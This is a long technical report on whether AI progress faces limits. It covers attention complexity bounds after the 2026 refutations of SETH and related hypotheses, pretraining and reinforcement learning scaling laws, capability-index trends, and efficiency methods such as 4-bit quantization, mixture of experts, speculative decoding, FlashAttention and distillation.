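*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) shows that even a very rough approximation of attention over n tokens takes nearly n² steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, and no program much faster than n² steps can guarantee a smaller error on every input. This holds once the vectors have on the order of log n entries and the entries can reach about √log n in size. If either grows more slowly, attention can be approximated with tiny errors in near-linear time.

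They also proved that preparing the KV cache in advance does not make decode much faster in the worst case. To see why, suppose a program could prepare a cache of g tokens in g³ steps and then answer each query in g^(1−δ) steps. We could split the n keys of an OV problem into groups of g = n^(1/3). Preparing all the groups would take n^(5/3) steps and running every query on every group would take n^(2−δ/3), for a total again well below n².

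These proofs cover programs that must work on every possible input. Real texts have structure that a program can exploit. The proofs also do not apply to models with a different kind of attention, because those models compute something else.

### What the results of autumn 2026 changed

Within a few weeks, AI systems helped refute most of the hypotheses on which such proofs rest.

| Hypothesis | Status | Use in proofs about attention |
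|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | false | none |
| All-pairs shortest paths | false | none |
| SETH | false | assumption in most published proofs |
| Hyperclique | false | indirect, as support for OV with longer vectors |
| OV | open | sufficient on its own |

In early October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed how to find three numbers that add up to zero in n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and the shortest paths between all points of a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. The same method speeds up every hard problem on the paper's list except satisfiability and orthogonal vectors (OV), so the proofs about attention were unaffected.

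Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm for satisfiability. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis are false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a computer-checked proof.

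Haverbeck and colleagues' theorem assumes SETH, so as stated it no longer rules anything out. But a fast program for k-SAT does not give one for OV, because the conversion works only in the other direction. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the OV conjecture is still open. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, derive a near-quadratic lower bound from the OV conjecture alone, provided that the number of entries per vector grows with the text, however slowly. The marker argument above also assumes only the OV conjecture, and it rules out fast rough answers as long as the scores can be somewhat larger than in Haverbeck and colleagues' theorem.

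#### How safe the OV conjecture is

The conjecture has less support than it had in September. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed another argument for it, which concerned longer vectors. Chukhin proved the conjecture for circuits of fixed depth made of AND and OR gates, at least for vectors somewhat longer than log n. But such circuits are weak, and need exponentially many gates just to tell whether the number of ones in their input is odd. Fischer notes that all the recent refutations used algebra, which these circuits cannot easily do, so Chukhin's proof does little to rule out a similar refutation of the OV conjecture.

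*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older hypothesis, which rules out only running times of 2 to the power n^(1−ε) for satisfiability. The older hypothesis is too weak to support the OV conjecture, because even a very fast OV program would give a satisfiability program slower than those already known. The paper also lists a stronger hypothesis, for formulas with clauses of any length, which remains open and would still support the OV conjecture for longer vectors.

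Refuting OV might change little in practice. At a million tokens, reducing the number of steps from n² to n^1.9992 would save about 1% of the running time, even if each step took no longer. The satisfiability algorithms are no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of the same type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

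Huang and Chen's own algorithm for attention illustrates the same problem. For vectors with d entries, it takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. That is nearly linear for two or three entries, but the vectors in Llama's attention heads have 128, which makes the exponent 1.97. At a million tokens, this would save about a third of the steps, but extra factors left out of this estimate would probably add far more steps than that.

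### Why these limits don't show a plateau

The quadratic arithmetic, the growing cache and the lower bounds on attention limit what a developer can do with a given budget. They could slow progress if future gains required ever longer texts, because reading ten times as much text takes up to a hundred times as much arithmetic. They do not limit how well a model can perform on texts of a length its developer can afford.

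The TC⁰ result is a limit on ability, but it applies only when a model answers without writing intermediate steps, and reasoning models already write them. The loss of accuracy on long texts is also a limit on ability, but the measured loss varies widely between models, and no theorem shows that it must persist.

Transformers have improved greatly since 2017, even though they have had quadratic attention and a fixed number of layers throughout. Because these constraints have not tightened, they cannot by themselves explain why progress would stop now. The recent refutations are also hard to reconcile with a low limit on what transformers can do. Claude discovered the algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths, and Fischer obtained his result in a long chat with OpenAI's Astra, with little human input.

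## Whether larger training runs still pay off

By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-6 Astra used about 14 times as much computation as GPT-5. Researchers can predict fairly precisely how much such an increase improves a model's guesses about the next token, but they find it much harder to predict what the model will then be able to do.

### The scaling law for pretraining

Developers use loss to measure how well a model predicts text. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then average over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of 1.97, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

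In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that gives the loss L for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. Together they make up the reducible loss. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

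| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the training runs, which they reconstructed from the colored dots in a published graph. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. One of DeepMind's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind also rounded β to 0.28 in the published text, which made the third term about 13% too large for a typical run. With the new constants, the best ratio is around 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods.

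#### What ten times the computation buys

Under the 6ND rule, a larger model has to read less text if the budget is fixed. The loss is lowest when shifting a little computation from one to the other no longer helps:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If a developer keeps to this balance, parameters and text both grow roughly with the square root of the computation C. The reducible loss then shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). For the refit, the exponent is 0.178:

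10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the reducible loss by 34%, or by 30% with the original constants.

More computation lowers the total loss by a much smaller percentage than the reducible loss. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the computation would lower the total to 1.921. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect model could reach only 16.2%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation, or roughly two and a half years of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year.

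*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training computation. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it takes less computation to run. SmolLM3, for example, used about 3,700 tokens per parameter. By the refit, a 41-billion-parameter model trained with the same computation would have had a reducible loss of 0.19 instead of SmolLM3's 0.28, but would have needed about 13 times as much computation to generate each token.

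### Why a small change in loss can matter a lot

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether an answer is right. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) therefore calls the loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

Tasks with many steps make the relationship more uneven still. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of steps, one mistake ruins the task, and the error rate falls by 34% with each tenfold increase in computation. Nothing guarantees that errors fall as fast as loss, but the example shows what happens if they do:

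| Computation | Errors per step | Success, 1 step | Success, 5 steps | Success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 10× | 6.6% | 93% | 71% | 3% |
| 100× | 4.4% | 96% | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000× | 2.9% | 97% | 86% | 23% |

Someone who tests the model only on single steps would conclude that progress has nearly stopped, even though on 50-step tasks the model has gone from useless to succeeding almost a quarter of the time.

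Real benchmarks behave similarly. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score mentioned earlier. A small improvement in a model raises its score a lot in the steep middle of the curve, but even a large improvement barely changes the score near 0% or 100%.

### The case for diminishing returns

The scaling law implies diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computation removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so each successive increase reduces the loss by less. Companies are still increasing their spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold, although much of the money goes to serving customers rather than training.

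#### Running short of text

Training text has to grow with the square root of computation. A dense model trained with GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would ideally have 2.8 trillion parameters and be trained on 56 trillion tokens, five times as many as SmolLM3 was. Ten times as much computation would require almost 180 trillion tokens. The amount of good text people write grows much more slowly than that.

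A text shortage would slow progress gradually. Suppose only 56 trillion tokens of text existed, and developers put all additional computation into larger models. Under the refit, the first tenfold increase in computation would still cut the reducible loss by 30%, the second by 19% and the third by 10%. With enough new text, each tenfold increase would cut it by 34%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because in Hoffmann's formula a larger model is always better. In practice, a large model trained on too little text can memorize it, a problem called overfitting. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, which grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of text. It also treats the number of passes through the text as a separate variable. The new formula predicted the results of larger runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests. Under this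 formula, as text gets more expensive, it is better to buy less text, make more passes through it and train a smaller model.

#### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter collected reports that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Text written by older models was a poor substitute because it made the new model resemble them.

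OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scaling law explains part of the disappointment. GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much computation as GPT-3, which should have roughly halved the reducible loss. GPT-4.5's cluster had about 13 times the peak speed of GPT-4's, so a training run of similar length should have cut the remaining reducible loss by a little over a third.

GPT-4.5 also looks better in hindsight. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, two points above the trend line for models of its kind. But OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7.

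### Reasoning models and time to think

Reasoning models such as o1 write at length before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check which attempts succeeded.

Developers can train a reasoning model on more problems, and users can let it write for longer. Both use more computation, and OpenAI found that both raised o1's scores on a difficult test. Noam Brown, a researcher there, reported an extreme case from poker, in which letting a program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

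The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that OpenAI's graph gave no absolute numbers and showed computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains again required exponentially more computation. o1-preview also cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o.

Training uses compute once, while longer thinking uses more compute for every answer. Suppose a model of Chinchilla's size writes 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 10,000, and that this improves it as much as ten times the training compute would. The longer thinking then takes less total compute for up to about 550 million answers. A popular chatbot would give more answers than that, so the larger training run would take less compute overall.

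DeepSeek's models allow an unusually clean comparison because the company built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, so both have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, used only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

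### The capability trend up to November 2026

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the reasoning models and the other models that set ECI records. The record rose by 14 points per year for reasoning models and by 6 points per year for the others. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When Epoch AI introduced the scale, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a model completing tasks roughly twice as long, measured by the time people need for them. At that rate, task length doubled about every four months for reasoning models and every ten months for the others.

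Epoch AI's line ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending it allows a comparison with later models:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend line at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 |
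| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

Epoch AI expected 90% of new record models at that date to score between about 164 and 174, and Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in November, though this moved scores by only about one point on average. Short periods can also misleadingly suggest a slowdown. No model released in July or the first half of August beat Fable 5, and by mid-August the record was two points below the line.

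GPT-6 Astra's first score was 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where it trails Claude Fable 5.1 by three points.

The faster trend doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused all of the improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Pretraining has also continued to grow, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

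The fast period could be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of the total budget. At 3.75%, a developer can increase it 27-fold before it matches pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase between o1 and o3. Once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The index shows no sign of a slowdown so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment of Anthropic that also found no strong diminishing returns, with AI-assisted research probably adding to the speed.

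### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning scales. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

share solved = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)^s)

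C is the computation used so far, C½ is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For the best method tested, s was about 2, so twice C½ brings 80% of the gain and ten times C½ brings 99%. A single run of reinforcement learning therefore levels off much sooner than pretraining. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run correctly predicted the second half.

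The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. A much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Larger pretraining runs can therefore also improve the results of reinforcement learning by giving it a better model to start from.

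The ceiling is hard to determine before a run gets close to it. On the S-curve, the gain from each doubling of computation is small at first, largest halfway up and small again near the top. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so it measured only the slope in the middle.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line that never levels off. Both fit the first 200 training steps of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B almost perfectly. When the team extended training to 350 steps, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code leveled off on several benchmarks.

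#### New abilities or better choices

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose better among methods it already has. They often test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. In most of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, the trained model solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original model solved more within 1,024 attempts. Training had apparently made some useful but rare approaches even rarer.

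The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved. Success on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.7 methods per question, down from the original model's 3.2. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may have been able to use those methods, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified mathematical model that changing how often a model uses each method can produce both the gains and the losses, without any new methods.

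After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A company therefore can't assume that more training in mathematics will make its model better at, say, planning.

### Telling the possible limits apart

If progress slowed, the cause could be the transformer, the text, the training objective (what training rewards) or the budget. Each would leave different evidence:

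| Limit | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Transformer | another architecture keeps improving with the same text, objective and computation |
| Text | the loss stops falling on old text and falls again with new text |
| Training objective | the loss keeps falling but useful ability doesn't, and a different kind of feedback helps |
| Budget | models stay on the predicted curve, but companies stop paying for larger ones |

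DeepSeek and OpenAI got past the apparent plateau of 2024 with transformers, so it was not a limit of the architecture. DeepSeek went from V3 to R1 by changing the training objective and letting the model write more before answering, and the longer output also eases the limit on serial steps. Changes to numerical precision, answer length and model size have similarly moved the ceilings in reinforcement learning. The transformer may still have a higher limit, but to find it, researchers would have to train different architectures under equal conditions at large scale.

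Outsiders can't easily tell whether leading models are short of training text, because companies don't publish the loss curves of their largest runs or the amount of new text in each. Budgets are not holding companies back yet, since spending on computation is still multiplying every year.

The training objective is currently the limit with the most evidence. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check but were weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people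 at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

These results show that models are behind on such work, but the models may still be improving at it. To find out, METR or Epoch AI would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models. If scores stayed flat while mathematics and coding kept improving, and then rose when developers trained models on expert judgments, the training objective would be the likely cause of the flat scores.

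## Doing the same work with fewer bytes and operations

Developers can also get more from the same hardware while keeping the transformer. They can store the model's numbers in fewer bits, run only part of the model for each token, check several guessed tokens in one pass, keep attention's intermediate results on the chip, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Each method eases one bottleneck but leaves others.

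### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how the format represents a model's weights with these values. The program splits the weights into blocks of 16 and divides each block by a scale factor that makes its largest magnitude 6. It then rounds each result to the nearest allowed value. To use the weights, the chip multiplies the rounded values by their block's scale factor.

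If the largest weight in a block is 0.30, the scale factor is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05. Four of the block's weights then change as follows:

| Weight | Divided by 0.05 | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 |
| −0.11 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.012 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of the others in its block. If the first weight were 3.0, the factor would be 0.5 and the other three would all round to zero. Small blocks limit how many weights are affected, but each block needs its own 8-bit factor, which adds half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model takes 3.6 times less memory than at 16 bits.

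#### Accuracy at 8, 4 and fewer bits

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the performance above random guessing remained in Alibaba's Qwen3 models after quantization with GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each rounding error.

| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
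|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 101% | 71% | 31% | 6% |
| 1.7 billion | 101% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 95% | 72% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 96% | 81% | 2% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 88% | 8% |

It is well established that 8-bit models lose little or no accuracy. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, which found no measurable loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1–3% with 8-bit integers. Results at 4 bits vary more. Most of the 4-bit methods in *Towards Green AI* (2026) lowered accuracy substantially, and smaller models lost the most. At 3 bits, whether a model is usable can depend on the method. Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its performance with plain rounding but 91% with SPQR, which stores the most sensitive weights more precisely.

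Most of those tests rounded only the weights. To use a chip's 4-bit arithmetic, the program must also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters kept 86–97% of their accuracy when both weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits.

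Developers can reduce the accuracy lost to quantization by leaving sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters whose quantized version averages 5.03 bits per number. Reducing the average to 4.85 bits lowered the score on a long-text test from 64.7 to 62.3. Raising the average to 7.19 bits brought no clear gain on any test.

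The quantized model scored 2.5 points lower than the 16-bit one on Terminal-Bench, which tests long tasks on a computer's command line, but 1.2 points higher on the workplace tasks of GDPval. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lost 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench and gained 1.9 on GDPval. The repeated drop on Terminal-Bench suggests that the loss on long tasks is small but real, though it may not show up in average scores.

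Smaller weights speed up decode because the chip reads fewer bytes from memory. Chen got a 3.6-fold speed-up this way on an L4. Smaller weights also leave more memory free. On eight H100s, an 8-bit Nemotron 3 Ultra leaves roughly 10 GB per GPU for caches and other data, while the 4-bit version leaves 40 GB. NVIDIA found the 4-bit version at least as fast as the 8-bit one, although the H100 has no 4-bit circuits and must do the arithmetic in 16 bits. Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache, and it speeds up prefill only on chips that can do arithmetic on the shorter numbers.

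#### Training in 4 bits

Rounding errors are more dangerous in training because they can add up over many steps. If a program always rounded a gradient of 1.4 to 1.5, it would move the weight slightly too far every time. NVIDIA therefore uses stochastic rounding, which rounds 1.4 to 1.5 80% of the time and to 1 the other 20%, so the average stays at 1.4.

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit precision. Its loss was less than 1% higher than an 8-bit run's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Both models scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, but the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% on coding, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model.

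Nemotron 3 Ultra later used the same approach for 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA estimated the gap with 16-bit training at less than 0.4% by switching to 16 bits for short stretches. A complete 16-bit run would have been stronger evidence.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The final losses were up to 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and up to 0.81% higher for a mixture of experts with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in 16 bits. When every layer used 4 bits, training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens. Short tests would have missed this, and even the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

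Most of the loss is irreducible, so even a 1% gap takes a lot of computation to close. By the refitted scaling law in the previous section, a model like Chinchilla would need almost twice the training computation to make up for a 1% higher loss, and 1.3 times as much to make up for a 0.4% higher loss. NVIDIA's GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so after making up for the higher loss, 4-bit training would be about 1 to 1.5 times as efficient as 8-bit training. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since most benchmark scores hardly changed and switching to 16 bits near the end of training closes much of the gap.

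#### Why little room remains below 4 bits

Going from 4 bits to 2 would shrink the weights by only another factor of 1.8 with the scale factors included, and a 2-bit number has four possible values. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with at least 4 billion parameters could still recall memorized facts at 2 bits if the blocks were small enough, but reasoning failed whatever the settings. Smaller blocks need more scale factors, which take up some of the memory saved.

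Developers can train a model with very short weights from the start, but *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats the result as equivalent to a model with fewer parameters. Below some weight length, a smaller model with longer weights is better. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues compared models by their total number of bits. They found that 4-bit models offered the best trade-off between size and reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

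### Mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, a small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts per layer and runs 22 of them for each token, plus a shared one that every token uses. Only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters are active for each token, so processing a token takes about a tenth of the arithmetic it would in a dense model of the same size.

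The saving in memory bandwidth shrinks as more users share a batch. If every token chose its 22 experts at random, a decode step for B users would read this many per layer:

512 × (1 − (1 − 22/512)^B)

| Users | Experts read per layer | Saving compared with reading all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 23-fold |
| 10 | 182 | 2.8-fold |
| 32 | 386 | 1.3-fold |
| 100 | 506 | almost none |

A busy server therefore still saves arithmetic but no longer saves bandwidth. NVIDIA compared its Nemotron model with Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Nemotron needs 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token, and it was slower on long prompts with short answers. When decoding large batches, it reads only 1.4 times as many weights, and it was 1.6 times as fast on long answers because most of its layers replace attention with a substitute that uses fewer resources.

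The method saves no memory capacity, and it adds communication between the GPUs that hold the experts. For prompts of 50,000 tokens, this communication took 15–20% of Nemotron's total running time.

The gain in quality per operation can be large. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B outperformed the older, dense Qwen3.8-27B with a ninth of the active parameters, although better training probably accounts for some of the difference.

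### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic during decode to check several tokens for each read of the weights:

1. **Draft.** A small model, or a few extra layers attached to the large one, guesses the next k tokens.
2. **Verify.** The large model processes all k guesses in a single pass, as in prefill, and computes its own probabilities for each position.
3. **Accept.** Going from left to right, the program accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for it and q the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token from the large model.

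Drafting does not change the distribution of the generated text. Accepted guesses produce each token with probability min(p, q), and replacements add the remaining p − min(p, q), where p is the token's probability under the main model and q is its probability under the draft model.

If the program accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, one pass of the large model yields on average:

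(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

With a = 0.8, three guesses yield 2.95 tokens and six yield 3.95. No number of guesses can yield more than 5.

Drafting takes time too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured acceptance rates of 75% for Llama 3 70B and 81% for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics. A pass of the draft model took 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model for Llama, but an estimated 37.5% for Qwen. With three guesses, the formula implies these speed-ups:

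Llama 3 70B: 2.7 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.125) ≈ 2.0

Qwen3-8B: 3.0 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.375) ≈ 1.4

Liu and colleagues also found the gain much smaller for Qwen, despite its higher acceptance rate.

#### Large batches

Larger batches use up the spare arithmetic capacity, so drafting helps less. With another drafting method, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.73 times for one request and 1.21 times for a batch of 128. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested drafting with a coding agent. It made generation more than 2.5 times as fast for one request, but slowed it down for batches larger than 32.

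The two results differ partly because the programs rejected many guesses in the agent's work, including 53% of those made by the method that was fastest for a single request. Once arithmetic limits the speed, checking a token takes about as long as generating one, so every rejected guess wastes time. Wang and colleagues reduced rejections to 26% by drafting only from earlier text of the same kind, such as reasoning or tool calls. Their method stayed faster than ordinary decode, with a speed-up of up to 2.02 times.

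Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods triple decode speed but raise total throughput only 1.6 to 2 times, because they don't speed up prefill. If decode takes a share f of the total time, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/3)

This gives 1.6 when decode takes 56% of the time and 2 when it takes 75%.

### FlashAttention

A simple attention program computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. It reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. For Llama 3 70B and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, this moves about 2.6 TB. Eight H100s take 0.1 seconds to move that much data, nine times as long as they take to do the attention arithmetic.

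FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the whole table. It loads a block of queries into fast on-chip memory and goes through the keys and values one block at a time. For each query, it keeps only the highest score so far (m), a running sum of the weights (l) and a running weighted sum of the values (o). When a block raises the highest score to m′, the program rescales the old sums and adds the new terms:

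l ← l × exp(m − m′) + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o ← o × exp(m − m′) + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′) × vⱼ

At the end, FlashAttention divides o by l. Suppose one block contains a token with score 1 and value 10, and the next contains a token with score 3 and value 20. After the first block, l = 1 and o = 10. At the second block, the program multiplies both by exp(1 − 3) ≈ 0.135, then adds 1 to l and 20 to o. The result is 21.35 ÷ 1.135 ≈ 18.8, the same as when the program handles both tokens at once. Apart from rounding, FlashAttention doesn't change the output.

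The original FlashAttention was two to three times as fast as standard attention, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). *FlashAttention-4*, written for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, reaches up to 71% of a B200's peak speed. It computes attention up to 1.3 times as fast as an earlier version of NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to that library.

Main memory is no longer the bottleneck for attention, but other parts of the chip now are. The B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100, but it computes exponentials no faster, and the bandwidth of its on-chip shared memory hasn't grown either. FlashAttention-4 therefore approximates some of the exponentials with polynomials, which it computes on otherwise idle circuits. The number of operations in attention still grows with the square of the text's length, and decode still reads the whole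 KV cache for every token.

### Distillation

Ordinary training text shows a model only one correct next token at each position. In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a smaller student learns to reproduce them. After "The capital of Peru is", the teacher might give 90% to "Lima" and 5% to "the", so the student also learns which other continuations make sense. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the student's probabilities q match the teacher's probabilities p:

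Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

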